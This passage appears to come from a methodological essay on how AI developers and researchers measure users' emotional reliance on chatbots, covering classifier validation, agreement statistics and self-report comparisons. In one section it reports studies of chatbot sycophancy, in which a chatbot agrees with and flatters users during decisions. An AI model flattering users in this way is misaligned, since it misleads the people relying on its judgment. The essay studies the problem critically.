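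The choice between counting messages and counting conversations may also have affected the trial's comparison of typing and speaking. Fang and colleagues counted messages and found that participants who typed showed the most emotional cues, above all sharing problems, seeking support and alleviating loneliness, whereas Phang and colleagues counted conversations and found more mixed results across the three versions of ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues suggest that people disclose more when typing because it is more private than speaking aloud. Typed messages may also contain more, since both teams note that people may put several questions into one typed message but ask a voice chatbot one question at a time. A typed message that holds as much as four spoken ones would be more likely to include a cue than any one of them, even if the two users disclose equally often.

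Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, show how much a result can depend on whether one counts messages or conversations. Five members of the team labelled 114 conversations donated by adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that consisted only of role-play. They looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, their term for reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 9.8 per cent of users' messages but in 63.2 per cent of conversations. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the second would probably be more alarmed.

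Five conversations contained 60.7 per cent of all the positive messages, so the rate for messages depends heavily on a few transcripts. Counting instances instead of conversations also changes which behaviour is most common. Nguyen and colleagues found users treating the chatbot as a genuine companion in 58 conversations and sharing their private lives in 35. But sharing private life had more instances, 608 against 457, because people who started telling the chatbot about their lives tended to continue for many messages.

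What counts as one conversation also depends on the app. On ChatGPT, a user can start a new chat for every subject. Among the 63 participants in the donated data with usable timestamps, the average history spanned 92 days, but the median was about two and a half hours. Rates per conversation from companion apps and ChatGPT therefore can't be compared without first comparing how long the conversations are.

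OpenAI's October 2025 announcement reports signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages. If the flagged users send as many messages on average as everyone else, about one in five of their messages must show these signs. If they send ten times as many, the figure falls to about one in fifty. Users at these two rates would be in very different positions, but the announcement doesn't include the message counts needed to tell which rate is closer.

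The choice of a weekly period also affects the rate. Someone who shows signs of attachment once a month will count in about one week out of four, so a monthly rate would be higher than the weekly one even if nobody's behaviour changed. A longer period also gives the classifier more messages to mislabel, which increases the number of users flagged by mistake.

### Cues from the user and cues from the chatbot

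Adding up labels is even harder when some of them describe the chatbot's messages, because those labels partly measure the chatbot's personality. In the trial, the engaging voice had instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to express its feelings openly, while the neutral voice had instructions to be formal and keep emotions in check.

The engaging voice triggered the classifiers for chatbot messages more often than the neutral one, as their instructions would suggest. More surprisingly, the text version, which used ChatGPT's default personality, triggered them more often than either voice. Fang and colleagues found the same order with a separate set of classifiers for supportive and unsupportive replies. On average, 47 per cent of the chatbot's messages were empathetic in the text version, 43 per cent with the engaging voice and 29 per cent with the neutral voice.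 Because the researchers assigned participants to the versions at random, these gaps are unlikely to reflect pre-existing differences between the groups.

Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of the platform with randomly chosen users, and name three classifiers that the heavy users triggered more than twice as often: Pet Name, Expression of Desire and Demands. All three label the chatbot's messages, so they show only that ChatGPT's messages to heavy users were different. They don't show whether heavy users are more attached.

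Some of these users may have asked ChatGPT to be affectionate. ChatGPT's Custom Instructions setting lets people describe how they want it to respond. But heavy users who had filled it in triggered the classifiers about as often as those who hadn't, so the setting doesn't seem to explain much. They could still have asked for pet names during a chat, or ChatGPT may have picked up an affectionate tone from them.

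Cues from users aren't independent of the chatbot either. If a person describes a painful childhood because ChatGPT asked about it, the Sharing Problems classifier should still return a yes. The trial's tasks had a similar effect. Participants given a personal topic each day, such as reflecting on their most treasured memory, triggered the classifiers for both sides of the conversation more often than the other groups. Researchers should at least report user and chatbot cues separately. With a label for each message, they could also check whether the user or the chatbot expressed affection first.

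Classifier activation rates for a version of a chatbot also depend on who chooses to use it. In a preliminary run on 398,707 conversations, OpenAI found that most classifiers activated three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where participants couldn't choose between voice and text, there was no clear sign that voice users showed more emotional cues. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice.

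### Reliance that spreads over many conversations

The user described earlier, who consults a chatbot before every conversation with a spouse, might produce sixty short chats over two months about how to bring up the holidays or the washing-up. Each chat is unremarkable on its own, so a careful classifier would label it "no". The user's score would then be zero, however the labels were combined.

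Sharma and colleagues argue that single instances of disempowerment may seem harmless but compound when repeated. Privacy restrictions, however, limited them to judging one transcript at a time. Phang and colleagues similarly warn that harm from repeated use may not occur within any single conversation, and may not be visible in the chats at all.

The study of companion apps includes a behaviour of this kind, which Nguyen and colleagues call compulsive return. The human coders found it once in 12,726 user messages, and none of the language models the team tested detected it. One case is too few to judge a detector, but compulsive return is hard to find in messages because it mostly happens between them. The models received up to five messages on either side of the one they were labelling. This context helps with sarcasm or a change of subject but can't show that someone has come back for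 the ninth time that day. Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety measures should respond to recurring patterns rather than isolated signals. Their classifiers could supply the message labels, but someone would still have to define which patterns count.

Fang and colleagues found that, among participants who spent a lot of time with ChatGPT, those assigned to non-personal topics reported more emotional dependence than those who could talk about anything. Non-personal conversations tend to contain few emotional cues, so a score based on cues could be low for some of the people who report the most dependence. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that these users may come to rely on the chatbot for decisions rather than comfort.

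Researchers can look beyond single conversations by linking the labels to a user and following them over time. Phang and colleagues did this for heavy users with at least 14 days of activity. For each classifier, they calculated the daily share of a user's conversations that were labeled positive and fitted a straight line to those shares. A rising line could reveal someone whose chats are becoming more emotional even though no single chat stands out. But the line is calculated from the same labels, so it would be flat for the person with the sixty chats about their spouse.

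A classifier would need information from several conversations to recognise that person's habit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that carries such information forward, though to guide ChatGPT's replies and not to measure anything. A model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use when a later request looks harmless by itself. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 internal evaluations. This is fairly good, but a mistake in a summary could affect several later judgments.

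The system covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time. Using the same method to detect emotional reliance would be much more intrusive. The signs are ordinary, such as asking for marriage advice, and may take months to form a pattern, so the company would have to keep notes on the private lives of many people who are in no danger.

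## Agreement with human readers

Researchers cannot correct wrong labels by adding them up differently. They usually check the labels by having people read some of the conversations, answer the same question as the classifier and see how often the answers match. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this with small samples, though OpenAI has published much less about the results.

### The developers' own checks

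Phang and colleagues checked each classifier in EmoClassifiersV1 against "a small set of internal conversation examples". For EmoClassifiersV2, they used a separate internal validation set for each classifier. They do not report accuracy figures, the number of examples, or who labelled them. Pet Name is probably one of the more accurate classifiers, since the model only has to detect a word like "honey", but readers cannot confirm this without figures. The team also notes that performance depends on the language model that runs the prompts. Researchers who use the prompts with another model would therefore need to do their own check, even if OpenAI had published its results.

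Anthropic began its 2025 study of affective conversations with two pilots on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The team labelled some conversations by hand, compared the labels with Claude's, and revised the definitions until the two agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. In the pilots, the team found that many of the conversations were requests for written content, such as advertisements for coaching businesses, so it added a classifier to remove them. It also merged psychotherapy with counselling because Claude's labels for the two overlapped so much.

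For the final check, three raters read conversations that users had chosen to send to Anthropic, for example with feedback or a bug report. They labelled 11 conversations separately, settled their disagreements, and then labelled a total of 100 independently. Claude's labels matched the human labels 93.9 per cent of the time on whether a conversation was content creation and 89.8 per cent on whether Claude had pushed back against the user. Agreement was lowest, at 84.3 per cent, on the type of affective conversation, the label used to calculate the published shares for companionship and roleplay.

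The 84.3 per cent figure comes from only 100 conversations, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 76 to 90 per cent, and the true rate could be below the team's own threshold of 80. If the sample had resembled Claude's ordinary traffic, it would have contained about three affective conversations and probably no companionship, and a model that always answered "other" would have scored about 97 per cent. Claude's lower score suggests that the sample contained many more affective conversations, which would make 84.3 per cent a better result than it looks. But Anthropic doesn't report the mix of conversations or a separate figure for companionship.

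Sharma and colleagues ran early versions of their classifiers on conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They kept the English conversations and sampled from every predicted grade, taking extra from those predicted to be severe. One person then graded 50 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales, including attachment and reliance, which produced 350 ratings.

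Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same grade as the human in 74.29 per cent of the ratings and came within one grade in 96.29 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human exactly slightly more often, at 75.71 per cent, but came within one grade in only 90.29 per cent, so the team used Opus for the main analysis. Exact agreement was highest for attachment, reliance and authority projection, so the scales closest to emotional reliance seem to work better than the others. However, each scale was tested on only 50 conversations, so these rates are imprecise. A scale with 40 exact matches would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 67 to 89 per cent.

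The classifiers for actualised disempowerment, which detect signs that a user has already acted on a false belief or regrets following advice, had a much weaker check. The team revised the prompts until the output matched their own judgment on a handful of positive examples, so those examples can't serve as an independent test. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many of them when they scanned the larger dataset the examples came from. This would be good evidence if they had read all the detections and counted the false ones, but they don't report a count.

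Some published checks compare one model with another, without human labels. Sharma and colleagues tested their first-stage screener on 5,000 conversations and found that it discarded 12.07 per cent of those that the larger model graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. That figure excludes any cases the larger model missed. Anthropic asked Claude which conversations were emotionally significant and found that 86 per cent of them also fell into one of its affective categories. This check is useful for finding gaps in the categories, but if Claude misjudges what matters to a user, it could make the same mistake in both answers.

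### Near misses

Agreement within one grade is easy to achieve on a four-grade scale. A program that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one grade of a human reader who chose "none", "mild" or "moderate", and would fail only when the reader chose "severe". On Claude's ordinary traffic, the classifier finds severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. If human readers found it equally rarely, this program would be within one grade 99.96 per cent of the time without identifying any severe cases.

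The team deliberately added severe conversations to the validation sample, which makes the test harder. Opus was off by more than one grade in 13 of the 350 ratings, so the program that always says "mild" would equal or beat it only if the human had graded 13 or fewer as severe. The human probably graded more than 13 as severe, given the added conversations. But a conversation chosen for its severe vulnerability may show no attachment, so "none" could still be the most common grade on some scales. Sharma and colleagues don't give the distribution of the human's grades, so readers can't work out how far Opus beat the simple program.

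Some near misses matter more than others. Anthropic's headline rates for attachment and reliance count only the severe grades. If the human grades a conversation "moderate" and the model grades it "severe", they differ by only one grade, but the model has added a conversation to the headline rate that the human would have left out. Exact agreement counts this as an error, but gives it the same weight as a confusion between "none" and "mild", which doesn't affect the headline rates. Readers of those rates would learn more from the positive predictive value, which here is the share of the model's severe grades that the human confirmed.

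Because conversations were chosen by their predicted grade, the sample is better for checking whether severe grades are correct than for estimating how many severe cases the classifiers miss. If the early classifiers wrongly graded a severe case as "none", it could enter the sample only as one of the few conversations drawn from that very large group.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be just as misleading when the label is yes or no. Suppose a person and a classifier label the same 1,000 conversations. Each flags ten for emotional reliance, but they have only five in common. They agree on 99% of the conversations, even though the classifier flagged only half of the ones the person did.

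| | Classifier says yes | Classifier says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human says yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Human says no | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The human reader and the classifier agree on 990 of the 1,000 conversations, or 99 per cent. Both flagged 5 of these, and neither flagged the other 985. Yet the classifier missed half of the 10 cases that the human found, and the human rejected half of the 10 that the classifier flagged. Agreement is high almost entirely because most of the conversations contained nothing to flag.

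Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Each rater says yes to 1 per cent of the conversations and no to 99 per cent. If both gave out their answers at random in those proportions, they would agree on a yes with probability 0.01 × 0.01 and on a no with probability 0.99 × 0.99, which adds up to 0.9802. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved above that level by the most they could have achieved above it:

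kappa = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two had flagged no conversations in common, their raw agreement would still have been 98 per cent, but kappa would have fallen to just below zero.

Kappa also changes with how common the attribute is. If a classifier catches 80 per cent of the conversations a human flags and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, kappa is 0.79 in a sample where the human flags half of the conversations. It falls to 0.57 where the human flags one in a hundred, although the classifier's error rates are the same. A kappa calculated on a sample with many added cases would therefore overstate agreement in ordinary traffic. Neither of Anthropic's checks reports kappa, and the percentages alone are not enough to calculate it.

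For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a disagreement of two grades counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. This would have suited the ratings from Sharma and colleagues well, since it gives partial credit for near misses.

### How far people agree with each other

Opus and the human labeller disagreed on about a quarter of the 350 ratings. This could mean that Opus is often wrong, that the human is, or that the conversations are hard to grade. A second human labeller would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Sharma and colleagues used only one.

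For its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI had psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations were desirable. The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of the conversations involved emotional reliance, but the clinicians were grading the replies, not diagnosing the users. Their agreement therefore doesn't validate OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. OpenAI also had outside experts review its definitions, which can improve content validity but doesn't test whether a classifier applies the definitions correctly.

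Whether agreement of 71 to 77 per cent is good depends on how many replies the clinicians judged undesirable. If they judged half undesirable, two clinicians would agree half the time by chance, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they judged one in five undesirable, chance agreement would be 68 per cent, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair".

Some judgments are much harder than others, even for the same experts. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model replied to Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. Two raters from a university counselling programme independently graded 60 replies on how much each soothed the writer, offered another way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the writer's account of events. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40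 for endorsement. The last figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

Raters can see comforting language in the text, but to judge endorsement they also have to work out what the writer believes about the situation and whether the reply expresses agreement or only kindness. Labels for attachment and dependence need at least as much interpretation, so they may well be closer to endorsement than to comforting language. This is a guess, because these raters graded replies and not users, but it would explain why a classifier could do well on affectionate language and badly on "potentially dependent".

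Readers' training also affects agreement. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to grade the same kinds of reply, with about three people reading each one. By majority vote, these readers identified only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60 per cent) that both experts had marked. These should have been the easier instances, since both experts had to agree on each one. A developer that checked its classifier against untrained readers could therefore penalise it for detecting instances that those readers missed.

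### Why agreement is not accuracy

The two language models that Chi and colleagues used as judges agreed with the average of the two experts' ratings on endorsement at 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.40 between the two experts. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are better judges than the experts, because averaging two people's ratings cancels out some of their individual quirks and makes the average easier to agree with.

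A rough calculation shows how much averaging the experts' ratings can raise agreement. It assumes that each expert's rating is the right answer plus some random error, that the errors are independent and equally large, and that weighted kappa behaves like a correlation. If the experts agree with each other at 0.40, a judge who always gave the right answer would agree with either of them at √0.40 ≈ 0.63, but with their average at √(0.80 / 1.40) ≈ 0.76. On these assumptions, the models' 0.63 and 0.65 fall short of the 0.76 that a perfect judge would score. A fair comparison would measure the models' agreement with each expert separately.

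Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared a model with individual readers. In their experiment, people discussed decisions with a chatbot, such as how much money to give to a stranger. Claude Sonnet 4 then answered yes-or-no questions about which arguments the chatbot had raised, and four research assistants answered the same questions for 160 of the conversations. Claude agreed with an individual assistant 79.0 per cent of the time, while two assistants agreed with each other 72.9 per cent of the time. The assistants answered yes to about 31 per cent of the questions, so the kappa between two assistants is roughly 0.37. Claude's kappa with an assistant would be about 0.51 if it answered yes equally often.

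Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the model may be more accurate than the assistants. They show that a model that is right 93 per cent of the time and assistants who are right 84 per cent of the time would produce almost exactly these agreement rates. The calculation works only if the model and the assistants make their mistakes independently. If they tend to misread the same passages, their accuracy could be much lower and the agreement rates the same.

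A classifier can achieve high agreement with human readers by consistently giving the answer that most of them would give, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a user jokes, "Well, at least you'll never leave me, unlike my printer," and 70 per cent of readers take it as a sign of attachment. Two readers picked at random will give the same answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A classifier that always takes the message seriously will match a random reader 70 per cent of the time, so it agrees with readers more often than they agree with each other, even though it is always wrong.

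Language models could plausibly pick up human readers' habits of interpreting emotional language, because they learn from text that people wrote. Models may also share habits with each other. The two model judges in the study by Chi and colleagues agreed at 0.75 on endorsement, and the researchers acknowledge that such judges could share systematic blind spots.

Claude did not always agree with Conlon and Schwardmann's assistants more than they agreed with each other. On a scale from 1 to 9 for how much the chatbot agreed with the user, the assistants' scores correlated with each other at 0.42 and with Claude's at 0.30, though this difference could be due to chance. Claude also gave higher scores overall. In conversations with the standard chatbot, its average rating was 7.5 for agreement, compared with the assistants' 5.8, and 6.3 for flattery, compared with their 5.4.

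Correlation doesn't measure whether a classifier scores conversations consistently higher or lower than human readers do. If one rater always gives a score two points higher than another, their scores correlate perfectly. But a published rate of emotional reliance depends on how many conversations score above a threshold, and the rater who scores higher will put more of them above it. A classifier can therefore rank conversations much as people would and still produce a far higher rate than they would. Validation studies should compare how often the classifier and the readers identify emotional reliance, as well as how often they agree.

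### Whose conversations people may read

Anthropic and OpenAI can't solve these problems by hiring more readers, because no one is allowed to read the conversations behind the published rates. Readers can check a classifier's labels on conversations that users submit, but the level of agreement applies to ordinary traffic only if the submitted conversations are similar to it.

Sharma and colleagues ran the same screener on ordinary conversations and on conversations that users had rated. It kept 7.35 per cent of the ordinary conversations for closer analysis and 21.6 per cent of the rated ones, which suggests that rated conversations are almost three times as likely to contain something relevant. Examples of attachment are therefore easier to find in a validation sample of rated conversations, but the sample has fewer of the routine coding and homework sessions that make up much of the real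 traffic. If a classifier occasionally mistakes a frustrated programmer for a dependent user, the sample may contain too few programmers to reveal the error.

Accuracy can vary widely with the kind of text. Anthropic tested its sentiment classifier on three standard collections. The classifier correctly labelled 92.4 per cent of IMDB film reviews and 84.1 per cent of examples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. On tweets, which also had a neutral category, it was right 67.6 per cent of the time, not far below the best published result of 73.4 per cent. The team read the disagreements and found that most arose because the classifier judges the tone of the language, while the collections often record the writer's opinion of something. None of these texts is a private conversation with a chatbot, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the classifier works on those.

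Donated conversations are closer to real use, but donors choose what to share. Nguyen and colleagues excluded pure role-play from their companion-app chats. This makes sense for a study of real relationships with chatbots, but it removes some of the conversations that a classifier is most likely to misread. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial did not choose which chats to share, but they all knew they were in a study, and some were talking about assigned topics.

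Synthetic conversations don't put anyone's privacy at risk, so researchers can read all of them and check how the classifier labels each one. They can also write as many as they like, include rare cases, and decide the correct labels in advance. When Sharma and colleagues reviewed the grader in one of their synthetic experiments, they found that it sometimes gave different grades to replies with no apparent difference between them. Such inconsistency is much harder to detect when nobody is allowed to read the text.

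A person who writes a test conversation from a definition of dependence will tend to write one that fits the definition. The invented user says "I can't get through my day without you", and the classifier flags it. Real users are more likely to mention in passing that they checked with the chatbot before replying to their sister. High accuracy on synthetic examples shows that the classifier can detect what its designers had in mind, and a failure there is a good reason to fix the prompt. But synthetic examples can't show how well the classifier works on messages from people who have never seen the definition.

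A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of users for permission to have people read their recent conversations. The readers' labels could also help correct the published rate for the classifier's errors. Some users would refuse, and the most attached might be especially likely to. To check for this, the developer could run the classifier on everyone in the sample and compare its rates for those who agreed and those who refused, without anyone reading the second group's conversations. A large gap would show that the users who agreed were not typical. Similar rates would not rule out a problem, because the classifier might be missing more cases among those who refused.

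## Agreement with what users say about themselves

Human readers see only the transcript, so researchers have to ask flagged users whether they are lonely or dependent and compare the answers with the classifier's labels. OpenAI has done this with heavy users of its voice mode and with participants in its trial with MIT, and independent teams have begun to do it with chats that users donate. So far, the results are better evidence that the labels indicate loneliness than that they indicate dependence.

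### Users who call ChatGPT a friend

In mid-November 2024, OpenAI invited heavy users and randomly chosen users of Advanced Voice Mode to fill in a short survey. To compare the answers with the classifiers, Phang and colleagues used only the roughly 400 heavy users who had completed the survey and held more than 80 per cent of their conversations in English. They grouped these users by their answer to each question and calculated how often each group's conversations triggered each classifier.

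Users who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to score higher on both the broad and the narrower classifiers, including those for affection, attributing human qualities to the chatbot and seeking support. ChatGPT also used pet names with them more often.

The agreement between survey answers and classifier labels is evidence of convergent validity, but some of it comes from the wording. A user who considers ChatGPT a friend will probably call it one at some point, and the Alleviating Loneliness classifier counts such statements. The survey answer and the label then match because the user has said the same thing twice. Calling ChatGPT a friend is also a weaker claim than saying that one relies on it emotionally.

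The comparison uses group averages, which can differ even when a classifier is unreliable for individual users. Suppose that users who call ChatGPT a friend trigger a classifier in 20 per cent of their conversations on average, and other users in 10 per cent, but that individuals in both groups range from 0 to 60 per cent. Many users in the first group would then trigger it less often than many in the second. The error bars that Phang and colleagues give show how precisely they estimated each average, not how much individuals differ, so they don't reveal this overlap.

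It's also unclear whom the 400 users represent. The survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices, so heavy voice users who never opened the website would not have seen the survey. Those who saw it could ignore it, and the 400 are about 7 per cent of the roughly 6,000 heavy users whose conversations were mostly in English.

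The survey asked about ChatGPT in general, but the team ran the classifiers only on voice conversations. A user who typed their troubles into the website and used voice mode only for recipes might agree in the survey that ChatGPT is a friend and still score zero on every classifier. Cases like this would make the classifiers look worse than they are, whereas the selection of users could have distorted the result in either direction.

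### Lonely participants and dependent participants

The trial avoids most of these problems. Every participant filled in the questionnaires, and the team could run the classifiers on all the conversations from their study accounts. Phang and colleagues compared participants' early questionnaire scores with how often their conversations triggered the classifiers. Participants who reported more loneliness showed more affective cues, and those who reported socialising more with other people showed fewer. The team saw no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use.

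A measure of dependence should follow people's scores on a dependence questionnaire more closely than their scores on a loneliness questionnaire. In the trial, the classifiers followed the loneliness scores more closely. Phang and colleagues describe the classifiers as a group, so the one called Potentially Dependent may have done a little better or worse than the rest. But on this evidence, a "yes" from it gives some reason to think that the user is lonely and little reason to think that they are dependent.

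One possible explanation for the disagreement between the classifiers and the self-reports is timing. Participants reported their loneliness and socialising before the study began, but they first answered the questions on dependence and problematic use at the end of week one. A person who became attached in week three would therefore have a low early score and many emotional conversations afterwards. However, Fang and colleagues found that the week-one dependence score strongly predicted the final one (a coefficient of 0.76), so there were probably few such people. The week-one score also covers the same period as the first quarter of the conversations, which should have made agreement more likely. Comparing the classifiers' results with the final scores would be a fairer test, but Phang and colleagues report only the comparison with the early ones.

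Another possible explanation is that there was little dependence to detect. The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, about the minimum the study required. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales that start at 1. If nearly everyone gives the lowest answer, a classifier has almost no differences between people to detect.

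This explanation works well for problematic use, where the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.35. It works less well for dependence, where the standard deviation was 0.73, close to the 0.77 for loneliness, although the loneliness scale is a point shorter. Because the average dependence score was so near the bottom of the scale, a spread that wide means that some participants must have scored well above the rest. The sample therefore included dependent people for the classifiers to detect, at least by the standard of this questionnaire, which its designers wrote to measure dependence on a partner.

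The assigned topics may also have obscured a link. A third of the participants had to discuss something personal every day, which triggered the classifiers regardless of how they felt about ChatGPT. But assigned topics or noisy labels would also have obscured the link with loneliness, which was still visible. Repeating the comparison among participants who chose their own topics would remove the error from assigned topics, but would leave only about 330 people.

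Even the result for loneliness may not be specific to loneliness, because Phang and colleagues describe a consistent trend across classifiers, not just those for loneliness. Lonely people may have more personal conversations of every kind. To show that the loneliness classifier measures loneliness in particular, the team would need to find that its results correlate more strongly with questionnaire scores than, say, the trust classifier's results do.

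### Time spent with the chatbot

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT triggered the classifiers more often. They also reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, and Phang and colleagues describe the two findings as consistent with each other. This agreement does not show that the classifiers detect dependence, because any two measures that increase with hours of use will tend to increase together.

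Suppose classifier scores correlate at 0.4 with hours of use, reported dependence correlates at 0.3 with hours, and nothing else connects the scores and reported dependence. The scores and reported dependence will then correlate at 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In a trial with 981 people, that correlation would easily be statistically significant by the usual tests, although the classifier would have detected only heavy use.

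Researchers can remove the part that hours explain by calculating a partial correlation. If *r*(A,D) is the correlation between activation and dependence, and *r*(A,H) and *r*(D,H) are their correlations with hours, then:

partial correlation = (*r*(A,D) − *r*(A,H) × *r*(D,H)) / √((1 − *r*(A,H)²) × (1 − *r*(D,H)²))

In the example, the numerator is 0.12 − 0.12, so the partial correlation is zero. If the observed correlation were 0.30, the partial correlation would be about 0.21, and the classifier would provide information that the hours alone do not.

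For the trial, the best version of this analysis would be a regression that predicts each participant's final dependence from their classifier score, corrected for conversation length. It would control for daily use, week-one dependence, and the version and topic each participant was assigned.

Fang and colleagues' main regressions predict participants' self-reported dependence at the end of the study from their week-one dependence, age, gender, assigned group and daily time with ChatGPT. Participants who spent more time each day ended the study more dependent (a coefficient of 0.10). The regressions leave out the classifier scores, which the team used to compare the assigned groups. Adding the scores as one more variable would test whether they help predict self-reported dependence.

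Comparisons between groups offer a rough substitute, but their results conflict. By message count, participants who typed showed the most emotional cues, and with time held constant they also reported more dependence than either voice group. Fang and colleagues suggest that self-disclosure by both sides may help explain this. Participants given personal topics also triggered the classifiers more than those who chose their own, but they reported less dependence at the same level of use. Because the team assigned topics at random, this shows that getting people to have more emotional conversations doesn't necessarily make them more dependent. It doesn't show whether people who have such conversations unprompted are already more dependent.

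If dependence makes people use ChatGPT more, then long hours are partly a symptom of dependence, and holding hours constant removes some of what the classifier is supposed to detect. Researchers should therefore report the correlation both with and without hours held constant. The correlation with hours held constant shows whether processing people's private conversations reveals anything about dependence that counting hours would not. If it doesn't, a developer could count the hours without processing the messages.

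### Donated chats

Researchers outside the AI companies can pair chats with questionnaires too, because users can obtain and share their own chat histories. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, totaling 4,664 sessions.

The team measured companionship in three ways and got very different results. When participants had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8 per cent chose companionship. When they described their relationship with a chatbot in their own words, 51.0 per cent used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who donated chats, 92.9 per cent had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship.

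Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship is more common than users' stated motives suggest. That is plausible, but the classifier could also be flagging companionship where there is none. A single flagged session puts a person in the 92.9 per cent, and donors contributed about 20 sessions on average. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0 per cent of the sessions, and the team acknowledges that some of it may belong to a story rather than a lasting relationship.

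They also report that only 47.8 per cent of people who did not choose companionship as their main reason had such a conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the 92.9 per cent. Both figures can be correct only if more than 85 per cent of the donors chose companionship, compared with 11.8 per cent of the whole sample.

The forced choice is also a weak criterion, because a person who uses Character.AI mainly for fun and partly for company has to leave out the company. The researchers seem to have reached the same view. Their follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 439 Character.AI users again after an average of 12 months, and this time let them rate each use separately because the uses so often occur together. The study relies on surveys, with a language model sorting participants' descriptions of their relationships, so it doesn't test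 whether a classifier can recognise companionship in the chats themselves. It does suggest that companionship lasts, since people who used chatbots mainly for companionship at the start tended to report more of it a year later.

The 2025 study includes an analysis close to the one missing from the trial. Controlling for how intensively people said they used chatbots, Zhang and colleagues found that those with a larger share of companionship sessions in their chats reported lower well-being (standardised coefficient −0.27, 95 per cent interval −0.46 to −0.09). People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots also reported lower well-being, so the classifier and survey results agree on this point. The tables list all 1,131 participants for the chat-based result, but only 237 donated chats, so that result may depend partly on statistical estimates for the others.

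In the survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot (a coefficient of −0.03), but the chat labels showed no link between network size and the share of companionship sessions. This is weak evidence against the classifier because the interval for the chat-based estimate runs from −0.12 to 0.12, so the analysis could easily have missed a link as small as the one in the survey.

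A more recent study, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), has many more conversations and uses an established clinical questionnaire. The team collected the histories of 766 people who had also completed the PHQ-8, which measures symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. A small language model labelled the conversations, and the team compared the 195 people who scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms with the 571 below it. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

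| Average share of a person's conversations | Fewer symptoms | More symptoms | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% | 0.38 |
| Labelled as interpersonal problems | 2.2% | 4.4% | 0.37 |
| Labelled as mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% | 0.36 |
| Labelled as negative focus on oneself | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.45 |
| Held between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% | 0.36 |

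Heavy use is unlikely to explain these differences, because people with more depressive symptoms had about 238 conversations each with ChatGPT and the others had about 246. In this respect, the study is stronger evidence than the pattern across heavy and light users in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

But the labels are not very distinct. Depression is a different construct from loneliness, and the loneliness label separates the two groups about as well as the label for interpersonal problems. All four labels may be detecting the same general distress. More worryingly, time of day (bottom row) separates the groups about as well as the loneliness label and requires no language model. Sehgal and colleagues describe their labels as exploratory and unvalidated. They did not measure loneliness with a questionnaire, so they could not check whether the label tracks loneliness more closely than it tracks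 depression.

A difference between group averages does not guarantee that a model can identify individuals. The loneliness share is nearly three times as high in one group as in the other, yet the team's models were poor at predicting from language who was above the symptom threshold. The best one ranked a random person above the threshold higher than a random person below it only 59 per cent of the time, where guessing would achieve 50. Of the people it flagged, 34 per cent were above the threshold, compared with 25 per cent of the whole sample, and it missed about half of the people above the threshold. That model used categories of words rather than the loneliness labels, but the labels differ between the groups by a similar amount, so there is no reason to expect them to do much better alone.

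Studies of this kind also depend on who is willing to donate their chat history. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes an earlier study that recruited 2,884 regular ChatGPT users from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Only 767 (27 per cent) completed the study and donated their history. If the most reliant users tend not to donate, the sample will contain few of the people a classifier is mainly meant to identify.

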